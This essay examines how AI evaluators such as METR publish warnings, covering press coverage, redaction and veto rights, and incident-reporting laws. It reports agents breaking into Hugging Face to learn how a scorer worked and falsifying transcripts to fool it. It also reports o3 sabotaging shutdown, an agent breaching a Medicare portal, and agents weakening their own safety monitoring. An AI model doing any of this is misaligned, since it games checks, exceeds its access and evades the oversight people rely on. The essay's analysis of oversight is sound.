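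A result that disappears under clearer instructions may still deserve a warning, since customers write ambiguous instructions too. The warning should then give the rate of the behavior under each version of the instructions and quote the wording that prevented it. Quick checks are also weak evidence about everyday use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that laboratory scenarios are often unrealistic and proposes collecting incidents from real use as well.

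### Whether labels survive press coverage

METR publishes its less finished work on a separate page, *Notes*, under the heading "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", with a pointer to its main research elsewhere. By November 2026 the page listed 20 notes from the previous 15 months, ranging from a guide to AI safety laws to an argument that Anthropic's researchers were probably working more than twice as fast with AI. The same label covers all of them, so readers cannot tell from it which notes report measurements and which are guesses.

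Journalists often drop such labels. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, Alice Fleerackers and colleagues (2021) found that only about half of the news stories they studied about COVID-19 preprints indicated that the research was uncertain. No comparable count exists for AI research, but there are examples. On 30 May 2025, days after Palisade's announcement, Small Wars Journal (2025) described models defying explicit instructions and cited o3's 79 sabotaged runs as evidence of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation". In those 79 runs, o3 had not been instructed to allow shutdown. In October, TRT World (2025) reported that models may be developing a "survival drive", months after Palisade had called its own evidence hard to interpret.

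A writer can also repeat a paper's label without treating its findings more cautiously. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) correctly called the MIT document a working paper but assured readers that its statistic "isn't theoretical". Even *Lessons from a Chimp* was cited without its caveats. The paper said that its authors took the risk of scheming seriously, but David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited it as showing that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

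METR has had similar trouble. It measured how long a software task AI could complete, and many readers applied the result to every kind of work, although the paper discussed this limitation at length. Its next surprising result was that AI tools had slowed down some experienced programmers. METR (2025) assumed that many people would see only the main graph, so it put details of the programmers and their projects in the graph's title and subtitle.

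An overseer can put the main qualification in its most quotable sentence. Palisade could have announced that o3 sabotaged its shutdown "in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one". A journalist could still have left out the second figure, but only by cutting the sentence.

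## Who controls what overseers publish

A developer may be able to stop an overseer from publishing a warning, even one that has been checked and carefully worded. Overseers usually have to sign an agreement to get access to a developer's internal information. The agreement may include a veto right, which lets the developer block the report, or a redaction right, which lets the developer remove its non-public information.

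An overseer can avoid such terms by testing only publicly available models, but then it learns much less. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023. METR partnered with the model's developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

### How METR's terms have changed

Some of METR's early agreements with AI companies required it to submit evaluation reports for their approval. That condition did not apply to the public report from its *Frontier Risk Report* pilot in early 2026, and in October METR set out general principles on what it must be free to disclose. But Anthropic could have vetoed a later METR review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

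| METR's work | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it redact? | What could METR reveal about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* pilot, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving any of its information | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
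| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | No veto stated | Any non-public information beyond the outline of the scope and terms | Whether important information was missing that the two sides could not agree how to describe |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR stated that there were none |
| Assessment at Anthropic under the October principles, 5 November 2026 | No veto stated | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made them, and whether findings depended on them |

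METR had taken on the October review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, so the review may not be the step backwards it appears to be. It was also a light review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but not about veto rights in general, because if a company vetoed a review, the public would not see a statement about redactions or changed conclusions.

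A company that withdraws from a study without public notice creates a similar gap. Suppose five companies join, one gets much worse results than the others, and it withdraws. The published report could describe the remaining four accurately and still make the industry look safer than it is.

METR disclosed how its need for good relations with companies affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as any careful author might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which is a bigger loss to readers because a customer choosing between two models wants that comparison.

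The right to reveal redactions makes a statement that nothing important is missing more meaningful. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. He added that none of this material had affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that point, but they know what kind of material is missing.

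### Reasons for confidentiality

Anthropic presents its terms as a substitute for full publication, which it rules out to keep information from malicious actors and protect trade secrets. It gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

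Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was more specific. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety one. METR was reporting that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and details that helped other companies do the same would have made the danger worse. Because both motives would lead to the same cuts, an outsider can't tell which one was behind a particular cut.

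An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to limit what an evaluator stores, but they have less bearing on what it may publish, because information that is already public doesn't need protection.

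Giving companies some control over publication may also encourage candour. An engineer may be franker about a failed safeguard if the remark will not appear in a public report, and a company may hand over more records if it can check the draft for secrets. The pilot persuaded four competing developers to share their most capable internal models. The redactions and the option to leave silently probably made some difference, though nobody can say how many developers would have joined without them.

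Confidential access has not prevented METR from publishing harsh reviews. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence from elsewhere, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published both its original review and a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see the criticism as first written.

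A reviewer can also help the public judge a developer's redactions. For a 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has seen both can say whether the public version hides anything that would change a reader's mind, without revealing the redacted material.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe three visits totalling six days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

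OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit at the end of July. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put its data together, and OpenAI asked them back on 5 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again on 15 August and supplied a fuller set. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

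#### What the public learned

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. According to the investigators, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible hacking tasks, and these agents looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flags", the data that serve as proof of a successful hack, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly.

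The agents' motive affects what a developer might do to prevent another attack. These agents had already found a way to produce the answers and wanted to hide how they had done it. They feared a check that, as far as the investigators know, did not exist. Protecting the answers better would have made sense if the agents had wanted the answers. Here, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by confirming beforehand that the tasks were possible, although that isn't always easy to establish.

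The most worrying finding for other overseers is that agents had researched how to falsify the transcripts and sometimes succeeded. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another at least once. All the cases were small, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But overseers rely on transcripts to establish that a behaviour happened at all, so they now have a reason to compare them with records that the agent cannot access.

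#### How independent it was

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its plans for improvement. The investigators therefore could not judge whether the company should have acted on May's warning signs, which may be the most embarrassing question about the breach.

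Within that scope, the redactions look minor. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the public report can interpret the events about as well as she can.

David Krueger criticizes evaluators for depending on developers for access and wanting to stay on good terms with them. This criticism is harder to dismiss, because Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected their decisions during drafting and redaction. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they stand by their substantive claims.

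The criticism is more persuasive about what the investigators could not ask than about what they found, because their report of hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack reflects poorly on OpenAI. The investigators also didn't endorse the company's own account, which they had not seen before publication and which was outside their scope to check.

The team acknowledged other weaknesses that would have affected even an overseer with complete freedom to publish. Some of the agents' communications were missing from the data. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

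### An early warning threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic has set an "early warning threshold" for AI that dramatically accelerates its research. The threshold is meant to come before serious danger, so crossing it is a signal rather than a disaster. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was still speeding up its research by less than a factor of two.

METR disagreed on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. This warning came 113 days after 15 July.

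The two August documents differed less than it may seem. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the private version that its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a fair summary of its best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

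#### What METR could show

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind a longer assessment that METR published the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

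The main public measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
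| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 would give 1.24 and 2.6. These numbers cover the months up to October, and the threshold may define acceleration differently. But they suggest that someone with only the public evidence could agree that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a twofold threshold, but would struggle to say whether it probably had.

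Most of the evidence that might settle the question is missing because Anthropic redacted it. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help a government decide whether the acceleration is likely to continue or hit a limit.

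#### Is a verdict without its evidence a useful warning?

A redacted report can still be useful if the overseer is credible and someone can act on the verdict alone. METR told the public that a company might have passed its own alarm threshold, which the company's public report had denied. Other developers could then check their own figures. Mowshowitz was not surprised, but said that many people were, including METR's own team. He thought they were probably wise to revise their estimates, though needing a large revision showed that they had misjudged the pace before. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

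Anthropic also broadly agreed with the assessment. Because Anthropic had the data, its agreement is some evidence that the assessment was right, especially as the conclusion was uncomfortable. But it is not independent confirmation, because METR and Anthropic had looked at the same hidden evidence, and a company can gain from a reputation for fast progress.

The weakness is greatest where the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. If a hidden transcript showed an agent stealing a password, readers would mainly need to trust METR's honesty. With ambiguous material, they also have to trust its judgement on a question METR itself is unsure about. Outside scientists could contribute most in these cases, but the redactions leave them little evidence to examine.

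The verdict was therefore a good reason for somebody with authority to ask for the rest. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

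The refusal weakens Anthropic's case. The need to protect trade secrets from competitors justifies leaving them out of a public report, but a few legislators or their technical advisers could have read the evidence under a promise of secrecy. Anthropic may fear leaks, and a committee that normally works in public would have to show that it could prevent them. But if METR's staff are the only outsiders who may see the evidence, no other outsider can check whether METR read it correctly. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would at least take the decision about who sees the evidence away from Anthropic.

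### What the law makes developers report

Laws that require developers to report AI incidents to a regulator could bypass these agreements, because developers cannot redact those reports the way they redact an evaluator's. But most of the new rules apply only after something has gone badly wrong, and the reports go to a government.

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

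| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act also provides for earlier warnings. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This standard is much lower than requiring an incident to have already happened, and it would suit many of the signals that overseers find. After an alert, the European Commission can demand documents or evaluate the model itself. But the Act's article on alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the public might not know that the panel had sent one. An overseer outside the panel has no right to trigger an alert, though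 it can pass on whatever information its agreements allow.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve actual injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it. Much of what overseers find would therefore not qualify. Members of the public can also use the state's reporting channel, so an overseer could report a real incident that does qualify.

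New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order from June called for a framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework worked.

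The public sees little of this. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The European Commission would not say when it had received its report on the German wiki episode. SB 53 has a better rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may remove trade secrets, but they must describe, as far as they can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. Evaluators' reports could follow the same rule.

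### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how an incident can fall outside all of these laws. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

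None of the rules above would clearly have got the news to Australia sooner. Reports under the European rules go to European authorities, and even if the portal had been in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that a breach with minor effects was not serious. The California law would probably not have applied without an injury or a catastrophic risk, and reports under it go to California. The New York law was not yet in force.

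The Australian government also had the greatest need to know. It could have checked the portal's logs and fixed the weakness without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models, so the usual reasons for confidentiality hardly applied. A duty to tell the owner of an affected system within a few days, however small the damage, would suit this case better than a duty to report disasters to a regulator.

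An overseer's agreement could include the same duty. If an evaluator had found the breach in OpenAI's records that summer, a right to redact "any non-public information" would have let the company keep it out of the evaluator's report. The agreement should let the evaluator contact the owner of a system that an agent has entered, without the developer's permission and before the two sides negotiate the public version of the report.

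### OpenAI's promised standard

In September, after the wiki episode, OpenAI conceded that it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised to publish a framework. Its disclosures increased. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Disclosing the cases without one was much closer to an interim warning than its silence over the wiki had been.

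Readers of OpenAI's 19 cases cannot tell how many others the company considered and left out, or why cases from May took until the autumn to appear. A disclosure standard would commit OpenAI in advance to the kinds of incident it will disclose, whom it will tell first and how many days it will take. Outsiders could then notice when it was late. The standard would be even more convincing if an evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records could publish, without the company's approval, how many incidents had met the standard and how many of those OpenAI had disclosed.
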